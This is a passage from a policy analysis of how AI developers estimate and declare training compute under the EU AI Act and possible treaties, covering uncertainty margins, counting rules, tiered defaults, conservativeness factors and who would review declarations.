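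An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) contains the EU's rules for estimating training compute. A provider may use any method, as long as the result is, in its "best judgement", accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate. It must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin partly because providers have to make their first estimate before training is complete.

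The provider compares its central estimate with the threshold and does not have to add the margin. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith therefore files no notification, even though the true figure could be 1.04 × 10^25.

The Commission does not specify how confident the provider must be that the true figure is within the margin. If the 30 per cent margin were a 95 per cent confidence range, as in an inventory, and the errors followed a bell curve, the chances would be as follows.

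| Provider's estimate (FLOP) | Range at ±30% | Chance that the true figure is above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 to 9.1 × 10^24 | Under 1% |
| 8 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 | 5% |
| 9 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 | 23% |
| 9.8 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 to 1.27 × 10^25 | 45% |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25 | 86% |

The margin also disadvantages some providers. A provider that estimates 1.2 × 10^25 has to notify, even though there is about a one-in-seven chance that its model is below the threshold.

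These odds assume that the provider chose its estimate without regard to the threshold. A provider near the threshold may well choose the lowest figure it can defend. The guidelines do not require a second method, but running both would make that choice harder to justify. A provider that got 8 × 10^24 by one method and 1.12 × 10^25 by the other could hardly claim that the lower figure was accurate to within 30 per cent, unless it could explain the gap.

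The guidelines set the same margin for forecasts and for totals measured after training. A smaller margin would make sense for measured totals, which should be much more accurate.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain that they are not legally binding, but that the Commission will enforce the Act according to them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when practical experience or changes in technology require it.

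### An uncertainty budget

An uncertainty budget lists every source of error in a figure, the size of each, and their combined total. The one below uses assumed percentages for an invented model. Its developer trained it on ordinary text, then improved it with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The developer also used another model to write some of the training text (synthetic data) and has kept that text private.

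| Component | Estimate (10^24 FLOP) | Uncertainty | In 10^24 FLOP | Share of squared uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.0 | ±6% | ±0.54 | 57% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.8 | ±50% | ±0.40 | 31% |
| Private synthetic data | 0.5 | ±50% | ±0.25 | 12% |
| Total | 10.3 | ±7% | ±0.72 | 100% |

If the errors are independent, the IPCC's sum formula gives a total of 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP ±7 per cent, or between 9.6 × 10^24 and 1.10 × 10^25. If the developer misjudged all three in the same direction, for example because of one wrong assumption about utilisation, the uncertainty could be as high as 12 per cent. Both percentages are well within the Commission's margin.

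The central estimate is above the threshold, so the developer has to notify the Commission. The Commission asks for two significant figures, so the developer would report 1.0 × 10^25. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance that the true total is above the threshold is about 79 per cent.

Erben and colleagues, however, would not count the synthetic data. Without it, the total is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP ±7 per cent, and no notification is due. The two totals include different things, so even perfect measurement of all three components would not settle whether this model is above the threshold. Kyoto's conservativeness factors would not have helped either, because they protected against errors in an estimate after the Parties had agreed which sources to include.

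Erben and colleagues also propose that developers should not have to track small components in detail if these make up less than 20 per cent of the total. Here, reinforcement learning and synthetic data together make up 13 per cent, so a developer that left out both would declare 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If the omitted components made up almost 20 per cent, a model at 1.24 × 10^25 FLOP could be declared below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Erben and colleagues argue that errors of this size hardly matter because thresholds work on the scale of factors of ten. That is reasonable if the aim is to pick out the most advanced models, but the AI Act imposes its duties at an exact number.

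### Which computation counts?

The European Commission starts from the principle that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues count computation that directly updates the model's parameters, or that produces training material tied to the model's current state. The two tests give the same result for most of a typical training run but differ on borderline cases. Some rows below concern distillation, in which a large "teacher" model helps train a smaller "student", and reward models, which score another model's answers.

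| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could use the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training the teacher | Does not count | Does not count |
| Running the teacher for the student | Not mentioned, but counts under the general principle | Counts |
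| Training a reward model | Does not count | Does not count, unless the two models train each other |
| Failed experiments | Do not count | Do not count |

Many of these disputes are about tiny amounts of compute. Tuning Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, to human preferences with one common method took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for training the model it was built on. Including the tuning would make almost no difference to the declared figure.

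### Synthetic data

Compute used to generate synthetic data can affect the figure much more. Erben and colleagues exclude it because a developer can store the data and use it to train any number of models, much like text written by people. They also doubt that anyone could count this compute reliably. You can't tell from a dataset which model generated it or how many attempts the developer discarded. One well-known collection was generated with 17 models, many of them from companies that do not disclose their compute.

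There are legal and practical reasons to count synthetic data. A recital in the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, names synthetic data generation among the activities that belong in the total, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. A provider that left out private synthetic data today would be taking a considerable legal risk. And if compute used to generate data didn't count towards the total, a developer near the threshold could shift compute from training to writing better training text.

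The Commission's rule also has odd results. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100, but if the whole experiment fails and it uses none of them, it counts nothing. In the invented budget, a developer that used a tenth of its synthetic text and counted only that tenth would declare 9.85 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.03 × 10^25.

The Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data apart from other public text. On a literal reading, this exception also covers data that the developer generated and published itself. On that reading, the developer in the budget could put its synthetic text online and lower its total to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP without changing the model.

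### Reinforcement learning

The main difficulty with reinforcement learning is measurement. A language model typically writes several answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training then makes the better ones more likely. Writing an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes six. If the developer trains on only one in ten of the tokens the model writes, each token used for training takes 26 operations per parameter (10 × 2 + 6). A developer that applied the usual formula to the training tokens alone would count only 6 of those 26 operations.

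AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is a more extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and 10^11 FLOP to learn from it, a ratio of 540 to 1. Both sets of rules would count the search.

The hardware method counts all this work automatically, but it can't separate the work from other jobs on the same chips. So the ±50 per cent in the invented budget is plausible, at least for a developer that didn't keep separate records.

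The error becomes more serious as reinforcement learning makes up more of the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that later training took about 20 per cent of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and say they would not have predicted this a year earlier. If reinforcement learning were half of a 10^25 FLOP total, with the same percentage uncertainties as in the budget, the uncertainty of the total would be 25 per cent instead of 7. That would use up most of the Commission's margin, even without any disagreement about what to include.

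### Distilled and merged models

Distillation can produce a capable model with a small declared figure, since neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues count the teacher's training. But running the teacher can take more compute than training the student. Suppose a student with 50 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a teacher with 400 billion active parameters processes the same tokens, its forward passes take another 8 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. The guidelines mention only the teacher's training, so a provider might overlook these forward passes, though they plainly contribute to the student's capabilities.

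Developers can also merge models, for example by averaging the parameters of several versions. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP on a base model, trains two specialised versions from it with another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP each, and merges them. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once, which gives 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding up the total training compute of each version would count the base twice and give 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

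Erben and colleagues are more lenient when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model out of existing models. They suggest counting only the compute used to train the largest one, because combining models does not necessarily add new capabilities. A model built from ten others, each trained separately with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, would then be declared at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The Commission wants providers to include the compute behind all the combined weights, which gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues concede that developers could use their rule to hide compute, but they had seen no evidence that anyone did. Adopting the rule would give developers a reason to do so, because it could reduce the declared figure tenfold.

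### Models that keep training

All these totals are based on the assumption that training ends at some point, but if a developer keeps updating its model, the total keeps rising. The recital in the AI Act refers to activities "prior to deployment", but the Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release.

Suppose a model has used an estimated 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and each month of updates adds 2 × 10^23. By that estimate, it crosses the threshold in the third month. If the estimate could be off by 7 per cent either way, the model may have been above the threshold before the updates began, or it may stay below for about six months. The provider has two weeks to notify, and it can only count them from its own best estimate of when the model crossed the threshold.

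According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that continues training another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Any error in the original figure therefore carries over to the new company's threshold. If the first provider estimated 9 × 10^24 FLOP and was right to within 30 per cent, a third of the true figure could be anything from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

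## What would tiers and conservative defaults for compute look like?

A country that lacks good data for a category can use the IPCC's default factors, and it needs a better method only if the category is important to its inventory. AI developers have no equivalent system. The European Commission lets them choose their own method of estimating compute, and it has published no default utilisation rate that a developer with incomplete records or a reviewer who doubts a figure could use.

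Nobody appears to have proposed formal tiers for compute declarations. Erben and colleagues come close by recommending the simple design formula for most training phases, and a more detailed calculation if the chip records give a very different figure.

### A tiered scheme for carbon

A three-tier scheme exists for the carbon emissions of AI training. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) estimated these emissions for more than 5,000 popular models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. Training compute is one of the inputs, so they faced many of the same gaps that a reviewer of compute declarations would.

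The researchers sorted the models by how much the developers had disclosed. Tier 1 was the best documented, the reverse of the IPCC's numbering. Developers of Tier 1 models had disclosed details such as the type of chip and the chip-hours, so the researchers could estimate emissions in two ways and compare the results. For Tier 2 models, they filled gaps with typical values from well-documented models. For Tier 3 models, they knew at most the number of parameters, and estimated emissions from that or from the average of comparable models. Almost half of the repositories were in Tier 3, and about one in nine was in Tier 1.

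Wang and colleagues tested the method by treating known data as missing. Ninety percent of the Tier 2 estimates changed by a factor of about 1.2 or less, and ninety percent of the Tier 3 estimates by a factor of about 2 or less. They also compared their estimates with the emissions that developers had published for 292 models. Even after they removed the most extreme errors, about a quarter of the estimates were wrong by more than a factor of two. Some of that error comes from electricity use and power grids, which don't affect a compute declaration.

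Typical values were used to estimate a total for thousands of models, and they suit that purpose because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. But a threshold applies to one model at a time. If reviewers filled every gap with a typical value, they would underestimate compute for about half of the models with missing records, so a scheme for compute declarations also needs rules for making cautious estimates.

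### Three tiers for compute

The tiers in the next table are illustrative and modelled on the IPCC's. They do not come from any regulator or treaty proposal. The uncertainties are assumptions, and the last column gives the factor that Kyoto's table assigns to a category with that uncertainty.

| Tier | What the developer provides | Source of the utilisation figure | Uncertainty | Kyoto's factor |
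|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type and number of chips, first and last day of training | Published default | ±50% | 1.12 |
| 2 | Chips, hours and number format for each training phase | Measurements in each phase | ±20% | 1.06 |
| 3 | Complete logs and the model's architecture | Measurements reconciled with a count of operations | ±7% | 1.02 |

The ±50 per cent for Tier 1 is based on a default utilisation of 40 per cent and the usual range for language models of 20 to 60 per cent. As under Kyoto, the factor would apply only when a reviewer had to fill in a missing figure or replace a faulty one.

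Tier 1 would be enough for most models. For example, a 90-day run on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second cannot reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with fewer than 13,000 chips, even at 100 per cent utilisation, and exceeds it with more than about 65,000, even at 20 per cent. The developer would need better records only if the number of chips was between those two figures.

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, made a check like this for a language model from the information and news company Thomson Reuters. At peak speed, their chips could have performed 7.1 × 10^23 operations, far below the EU's threshold of 10^25, so they did not need an accurate utilisation figure to show that their own training stayed under it.

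At Tier 3, the developer has to explain why its two estimates differ. Suppose counters on the chips recorded 1.12 × 10^26 operations, but the design formula gives 8.0 × 10^25. If the logs show that the run recalculated every forward pass, only six of every eight recorded operations count, which reduces the counters' figure to 8.4 × 10^25. Attention could easily account for the remaining gap of 5 per cent.

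The paperwork for this need not be enormous. Erben and colleagues note that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half hour, which makes individual chip logs unwieldy. They suggest that regulators accept averages for each training phase. A reviewer could then ask for detailed logs from a few days of the run.

### Which phase needs the higher tier

Inventory compilers use their best methods for key categories. A developer could do the same for training phases, and Chen and colleagues have published enough detail to show how. They applied the Commission's hardware formula to each phase separately. Their own training totaled 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which excludes the compute used to develop the open model they started from.

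The last column of the table comes from applying the IPCC's sum formula to their utilisation ranges, treated as percentage points. The reinforcement learning rows include 32 extra chips that ran another model to score the answers.

| Phase | Compute (10^23 FLOP) | Utilisation | Share of compute | Share of squared uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 2.50 | 85.0% ± 1.2 | 54% | Under 1% |
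| Preference tuning | 0.05 | 66.4% ± 1.8 | 1% | Under 1% |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 0.43 | 35.0% ± 16.5 | 9% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 1.60 | 56.3% ± 19.3 | 35% | 87% |

Pre-training used more than half of the compute but contributed almost nothing to the stated uncertainty, most of which came from the second stage of reinforcement learning. Halving the error in that stage would reduce the uncertainty of the total from 13 to 7.5 per cent, while measuring pre-training more precisely would make no visible difference.

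The 13 per cent may be too low. If the ranges are one standard deviation wide, which is common in machine learning papers, the 95 per cent range for the total is about ±25 per cent. Both figures fall in Kyoto's 10 to 30 per cent band, which has a factor of 1.06.

A reviewer should still question the 85 per cent for pre-training, because it is far above the usual range of 20 to 60 per cent. Monitoring software often uses "utilisation" to mean the share of time that a chip is busy, and a busy chip can be working well below its peak speed. If Chen and colleagues measured busy time and the chips ran at 50 per cent of their peak, the total would be 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 22 per cent lower. That would be the largest error in the declaration, and a narrow range around the 85 per cent would not reveal it.

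The design formula could settle this. The model uses about 17 billion parameters for each token, so 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP of pre-training corresponds to about 2.5 trillion tokens. The developers know how many tokens they used and cite the formula as an independent cross-check, but they do not give its result.

They also measured utilisation on a smaller model and applied the percentages to the larger one, as a country might use a neighbour's emission factor. This may be a good approximation, but strict Tier 2 rules would require measurements from the declared run.

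A phase should also count as key if its share of compute is expected to grow; the same rule applies to inventory categories. Reinforcement learning would qualify at many companies. A developer that sets up good records for reinforcement learning now will have them when it makes up half of total compute.

### One run and several defaults

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 of the chips rated at 989 trillion operations per second and cannot document their utilisation. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP, as in California's law. At peak speed, the run would total 1.54 × 10^26 FLOP, so it crosses the threshold only if utilisation was above 65 per cent. The table shows what a reviewer could enter instead.

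| Reviewer's assumption | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% utilisation | 6.2 × 10^25 | No |
| 40% utilisation, multiplied by Kyoto's factor of 1.12 | 6.9 × 10^25 | No |
| 50% utilisation, as in the Commission's examples | 7.7 × 10^25 | No |
| 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range | 9.2 × 10^25 | No |
| 60% utilisation, multiplied by 1.12 | 1.03 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 40% utilisation, number format with twice the peak speed | 1.23 × 10^26 | Yes |

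Every row uses the same facts about the run, but the highest result is twice the lowest, so whether legal duties apply to the model depends entirely on the reviewer's assumptions.

The fifth row is hard to defend because the reviewer is cautious twice. A utilisation of 60 per cent is already a cautious assumption, and multiplying the result by 1.12 is equivalent to assuming 67 per cent. If 20 to 60 per cent is a 95 per cent range and utilisation follows the log-normal distribution behind Kyoto's factors, the chance that the run reached 67 per cent is less than 1 per cent. Each step looks reasonable by itself, and a reader who saw only the final figure would not know that the reviewer had taken both.

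The Kyoto guidance was not entirely clear about how to combine conservative methods with conservativeness factors. The UNFCCC told reviewers to choose methods and inputs that produced conservative estimates, and also to multiply the result by a conservativeness factor. But it warned them to take into account that the IPCC's simplest method for landfills already gave a high figure if the amount of waste was constant or growing.

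A compute scheme could avoid the problem by requiring central values for every input and applying a single adjustment factor at the end. The reviewer would publish the adjusted figure and the factor, so anyone could divide the first by the second to recover the central estimate. In this example, multiplying the central estimate of 6.2 × 10^25 by a factor of 1.12 gives 6.9 × 10^25. The model stays below the threshold, which is probably the right result.

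A single mild factor can still leave the estimate too low, though. Suppose the run used 25,000 chips at 55 per cent utilisation, for a true total of 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer withheld its records, the reviewer would enter 8.6 × 10^25, and the duties would not apply to the model. An open default of 60 per cent with no further factor would give 1.15 × 10^26. So it can make sense to put the caution in the utilisation figure, provided that the reviewer does not add it again at the end.

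### When the number format is unknown

The number format, in the last row of the table, differs from utilisation because the developer chose it and almost certainly recorded it, while utilisation varies continuously and a reviewer can only estimate it. A reviewer who confuses 8-bit with 16-bit numbers can be off by a factor of two.

Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest number format when jobs with different formats share the same chips, because ordinary monitoring can't separate the jobs. They accept that this may overestimate the total. This is a reasonable cautious rule for a narrow case, but it would be very harsh as a general rule for missing information.

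Suppose the developer in the example used 16-bit numbers for 90 per cent of the chip time and 8-bit numbers for the rest, to generate practice answers during reinforcement learning. At 40 per cent utilisation throughout, the total is 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the reviewer assumed 8-bit numbers for the whole run, the total would be 1.23 × 10^26, almost twice as high. Applying the rule to each phase separately would remove most of this error. The European Commission already tells providers to use a weighted average of peak speeds if they train on several types of chip, and the same method could work for number formats.

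The doubled peak speed can also make the estimate more conservative than it appears, because the default utilisation of 40 per cent comes mostly from runs with 16-bit numbers. A chip that calculates twice as fast does not necessarily receive data twice as fast, so its utilisation may fall. If 8-bit numbers made the run only 50 per cent faster, utilisation would be 30 per cent of the higher peak instead of 40 per cent, and the total would be 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold again.

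A published table of defaults should therefore give utilisation for each number format. It should also specify which peak speed to use, because manufacturers often advertise a higher one for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the numbers. If the developer will not disclose the format, the reviewer could assume the faster one and state that assumption, which the developer could correct by providing one configuration file.

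### Which direction is conservative?

Erben and colleagues' advice to combine the two estimates with a harmonic mean works in the opposite direction. The harmonic mean of two figures a and b is 2ab ÷ (a + b), which is always closer to the lower one. For estimates of 8.0 × 10^25 and 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP, the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10^25 and the ordinary average is 9.6 × 10^25. Both are below the 10^26 threshold, though one method puts the model above it. It is not unusual for the two methods to differ by a factor of 1.4, as they do here.

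Another problem with the harmonic mean is that it is always less than twice the lower estimate, however high the other one is. If one method gives 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the mean stays below 10^26 even if the chip records show ten times as much. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would only need to find one method that gives a low enough result.

Erben and colleagues propose the harmonic mean to make the measurement more robust. It limits the effect of one absurdly high estimate, but not of an absurdly low one, which a regulator has more reason to expect. It would be safer to use the higher estimate until the developer has explained the difference. In the Tier 3 example, the explanation reduced the estimate from 1.12 × 10^26 to 8.4 × 10^25 without averaging.

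The word "conservative" causes part of the confusion because people use it for errors in either direction. Chen and colleagues call a uniform utilisation of 30 per cent conservative, although it would have given less than half of the total they calculated. Wang and colleagues call six operations per parameter and token a conservative baseline, while citing a usual range of five to eight. Both use the word to mean something like "not exaggerated". Kyoto's negotiators used it for figures that err against the reporting country, so compute rules would have to state the direction of error.

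### Which percentile suits a threshold?

Kyoto's use of the 75th percentile left a one-in-four chance that an adjusted estimate was too low. That was tolerable because adjustments usually affected small parts of a large total. Even if all fourteen of Slovakia's adjustments had been too low by a third, its total would have been wrong by only about 0.4 per cent.

A compute declaration with no utilisation records is different because the adjustment covers the whole figure, so no other entries dilute the error. The figure is also compared with the threshold only once. If there is a one-in-four chance of an underestimate, there can be the same chance that a model wrongly falls below the threshold and none of its duties apply.

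For a single threshold, the choice of percentile sets how likely a model's true compute must be to exceed the threshold before the rules apply. At the 75th percentile, the rules apply when that likelihood is more than 25 per cent, and at the 95th, when it is more than 5 per cent.

The right percentile depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that missing a model above the threshold is k times as harmful as wrongly including one below it. Including the model then does less harm on average if

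chance that the model is above the threshold > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

The 75th percentile fits a k of 3. The table gives the values for other percentiles, with the factors that follow from the log-normal distribution for the three illustrative tiers. (Kyoto's 1.12 is slightly lower than the first factor because its band used an uncertainty of 40 per cent.)

| Percentile | Harm of a miss, compared with a wrong inclusion | Factor at ±50% | Factor at ±20% | Factor at ±7% |
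|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75th | 3 times | 1.15 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| 90th | 9 times | 1.30 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| 95th | 19 times | 1.41 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| 97.5th | 39 times | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.07 |

The choice of percentile matters a great deal when the uncertainty is ±50 per cent. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, using the 75th percentile covers models with a central estimate above 8.7 × 10^25, and using the 97.5th covers those above 6.7 × 10^25. If good records reduce the uncertainty to ±7 per cent, these figures become 9.8 × 10^25 and 9.3 × 10^25, so there is much less reason to argue about the percentile.

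The choice of percentile also depends on what happens above the threshold. If the developer must then test the model and report incidents, a wrong inclusion wastes some money, and the developer can end it by producing better evidence, so a high percentile is easy to justify. If the threshold is an absolute limit in a treaty, a wrong inclusion means accusing a state of a breach. Few governments would accept that accusation on the basis of a default utilisation, even if missing a real breach were much worse.

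Published treaty proposals suggest a way around this. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which specify thresholds. These four set limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, above which training is prohibited. Three also set a lower threshold, at a hundredth of the limit, above which training needs a licence or monitoring. Reviewers could use a conservative default at the lower threshold, where a mistake matters less, and require Tier 3 records from anyone approaching the limit. An error of a factor of two would then rarely cause a model that needs no oversight to be classified as prohibited.

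The 75th percentile remains sensible when only a small phase lacks records. If a developer has documented 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and the reviewer estimates the missing reinforcement learning at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, multiplying that estimate by 1.12 brings the total to 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. This is close to how reviewers used the factor under the Kyoto Protocol.

None of these odds apply to a developer that withholds its logs because they are incriminating. When records are withheld, presuming that the model is above the threshold unless the developer shows otherwise would be simpler, and harder to exploit.

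### Who should set the defaults?

Reviewers should not choose the factor for each case, since two teams could then treat the same gap differently. Under a compute treaty, a technical panel could propose the defaults and member states could approve them, much as under Kyoto. In the EU, the Commission could add a table of defaults to its existing guidelines after consulting people outside the companies concerned.

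The panel would need utilisation data, and little is public. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing compute rules rely on figures developers report themselves, and no jurisdiction it examines has an independent technical way to verify them. Regulators therefore probably have few measurements of their own.

Voluntary disclosures would be a poor basis for the table. Erben and colleagues warn that companies could release information selectively to influence where regulators set a threshold, and companies could influence default utilisation in the same way. A company near the threshold would benefit if the published utilisation figures were low. Chen and colleagues' figures may be too high for larger clusters, because they come from a cluster of at most 368 chips, and thousands of chips may spend more time waiting for one another.

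Their figures also show that a single default can mislead. If their chips ran as fast as they report, a reviewer who applied 60 per cent to every phase would still have underestimated the total, at 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 4.6 × 10^23. The reviewer would also have overestimated the compute for the first stage of reinforcement learning by about 70 per cent.

The declarations would be a better source. Regulators could collect the measured utilisation from every Tier 2 and Tier 3 declaration, group it by training phase, chip type, cluster size and number format, and publish only the distributions, so that companies would not have to reveal their own efficiency to competitors. The panel could also commission short test runs on large rented clusters to check whether the declared values were plausible. Until it had enough data, it would have to rely on expert judgement, as Kyoto's negotiators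 did for some categories.

The table would need frequent revision. The Kyoto Protocol's Parties revised their adjustment guidance almost three years into the second commitment period. That delay was tolerable because landfills and cattle change slowly, but chips change too quickly for it. The chips Chen and colleagues used have a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, more than twice that of the chips in the worked run. Utilisation can change just as quickly when developers adopt a new number format or spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning.

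A committee could realistically revise the defaults every year, and again whenever a new format came into wide use. Since training usually takes two to six months, the defaults in force on the first day should apply to the whole run. Otherwise, a revision could push a model over the threshold halfway through training.

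## Who would review a compute declaration, and how fast?

Kyoto's reviewers assessed emissions after they had occurred. Their final report on a country's 2008 emissions could arrive as late as March 2011, when the country could no longer undo the emissions but could still buy allowances to cover them. Frontier training runs last about two to six months. Kyoto's timetable gave reviewers 25 weeks just to send their first list of problems, and most training runs would be over by then.

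A late review can still correct the record and lead to a fine. But to affect how a developer secures or tests a model during training, a review has to start while the compute figure is still a forecast. Erben and colleagues identify six points at which the developer becomes more certain of that figure.

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Approximate model size, maximum compute available |
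| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Model design, amount of training data |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Settings tested on smaller runs |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, reserved chips |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual speed |
| End of training | 2 to 6 months later | Total compute used |

The study recommends that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources, because the forecast is reliable by then and most of the compute has not yet been used. But this leaves little time for a review before training starts. The study's summary puts the decision to commit resources three to four weeks before training, which is inconsistent with the rest of the study.

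The AI Act's two-week notification period can take up all the time between committing chips and starting training. A provider that commits its chips ten days before training and notifies on the last permitted day does so four days into the run. The delay matters less than it seems, because no run crosses a threshold on its first day.

### A provisional figure and a final one

Suppose a developer reserves 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, expects 40 per cent utilisation and plans to train for 75 to 100 days. The run will use about 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP a day, or between 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP in total. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the total could fall above or below it under this plan.

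A cautious reviewer would enter 1.03 × 10^26 as a provisional figure. The reviewer would base it on the longest planned run and apply no further conservativeness factor. The duties would then apply from the start. If the logs later showed that training had stopped after 85 days at 38 per cent utilisation, the final figure would be 8.3 × 10^25 and the duties would end.

The developer would have spent about three months carrying out duties that turned out not to apply. A running total works better for an absolute limit, where such a mistake would be far more serious. This run would reach 10^26 FLOP only on day 98, so a reviewer who measured its actual speed after a month would still have more than two months to warn the developer.

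Developers should have the information they need to report in time. According to Erben and colleagues, by the time developers commit resources, they can report the chips allocated to each training phase, the expected utilisation, the number format, and the shortest and longest planned duration. Erben and colleagues recommend further reports after training and when the model is final. For models that never stop training, they suggest that the developer give notice when it commits to a plan that would cross the threshold within a set period.

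The EU's rules already treat early and late declarations differently. If a provider notifies the European Commission and then persuades it that the model is not among the most advanced, the provider's extra duties end only on the day it learns of the decision. A provider that fails to notify when required has those duties from the moment the model met the condition, and may also be fined. Declaring early can therefore mean some extra duties for a model that turns out to be harmless, but staying silent is riskier.

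### Who could do the work?

If a compute review took as much work as a centralised inventory review (83 working days, by Pulles's estimate) and had to finish within two weeks, it would need eight or nine people at once. Twenty reviews a year would be full-time work for only seven or eight people, but developers will not space out their training runs to suit reviewers, so reviews could overlap and require more staff.

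The workload depends on the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite aggressive projections of hundreds of models above 10^25 FLOP by 2026 and recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26, partly because regulators could not assess so many. A hundred reviews a year at 83 days each would require about 38 full-time staff. Most declarations would need much less work because their figures would be far from the threshold.

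The people who know most about large training runs generally work for AI developers or their chip and cloud suppliers. Some outside researchers depend on developers for grants, computing credits or access to models. Probably few people are both competent and independent, though nobody seems to have published a count.

If states nominated reviewers, as they did for the UNFCCC roster, this shortage would become a diplomatic problem. Kyoto's rule against reviewing one's own country would bar American and Chinese experts from reviewing their own countries' developers, which would exclude much of the available expertise from the most important cases. Each government would also be asked to show the other's nominees its leading companies' training records, which are more sensitive than the cement statistics in a greenhouse gas inventory.

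A standing inspectorate would have its own salaried staff, ready to start as soon as a declaration arrived. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs its inspectors this way. But states can refuse individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced ones. A compute inspectorate with ten specialists would struggle to do its work if states refused many of them. It would also have to compete with AI companies' salaries, and its staff could lose touch with current training methods after a few years away from the industry.

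The EU has a panel of outside experts to advise the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists compute measurement as one of the eight fields they cover. Most are academics, and eleven come from outside the European Economic Area, including two Americans and one member from China. Recruitment took almost a year from the call for applications, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), so a treaty body would have to start recruiting experts before its first dispute.

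Members serve for two years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars them from working for an AI provider during that time, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish a declaration of their interests. The rule does not exclude former employees of AI providers. That is sensible because so much of the knowledge comes from inside the companies, but it makes the published declarations important.

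The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to consider whether experts who evaluate a model on its behalf have had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, or share ownership, management or staff with one. Such a tie does not automatically disqualify an expert. The model's provider can object to the choice of expert, and the Commission can end an appointment if the expert's independence is in serious doubt.

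The panel has real powers, but they are slow to use. If a majority of members suspect that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, including the compute threshold, they can send the AI Office a formal alert. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. To obtain a provider's records, the panel member in charge of a task needs the support of a third of the members, or 20 people. The Office then has another two weeks to decide whether the request is justified, and the provider has to answer only after that. By then, the interval between committing resources and starting training would be over.

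The panel is therefore better suited to advising on difficult cases than to checking every declaration. Its members are paid only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so they apparently prepare alerts on their own initiative unpaid. Routine checks need permanent staff, and the AI Office may have too few. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

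A compute treaty could use a small permanent staff and a list of outside experts. The staff would check the arithmetic and ask for missing records, and the experts would help with the few declarations close to the threshold.

### What would reviewers have to see?

Developers can show a reviewer their chip counts at relatively little risk. Some even publicize them, as Meta did when it announced that it was acquiring 350,000 of one type of Nvidia chip. A model's architecture and the amount of data it was trained on are more sensitive, because competitors could learn from them. This is one reason Erben and colleagues mainly recommend hardware-based measurement for regulation.

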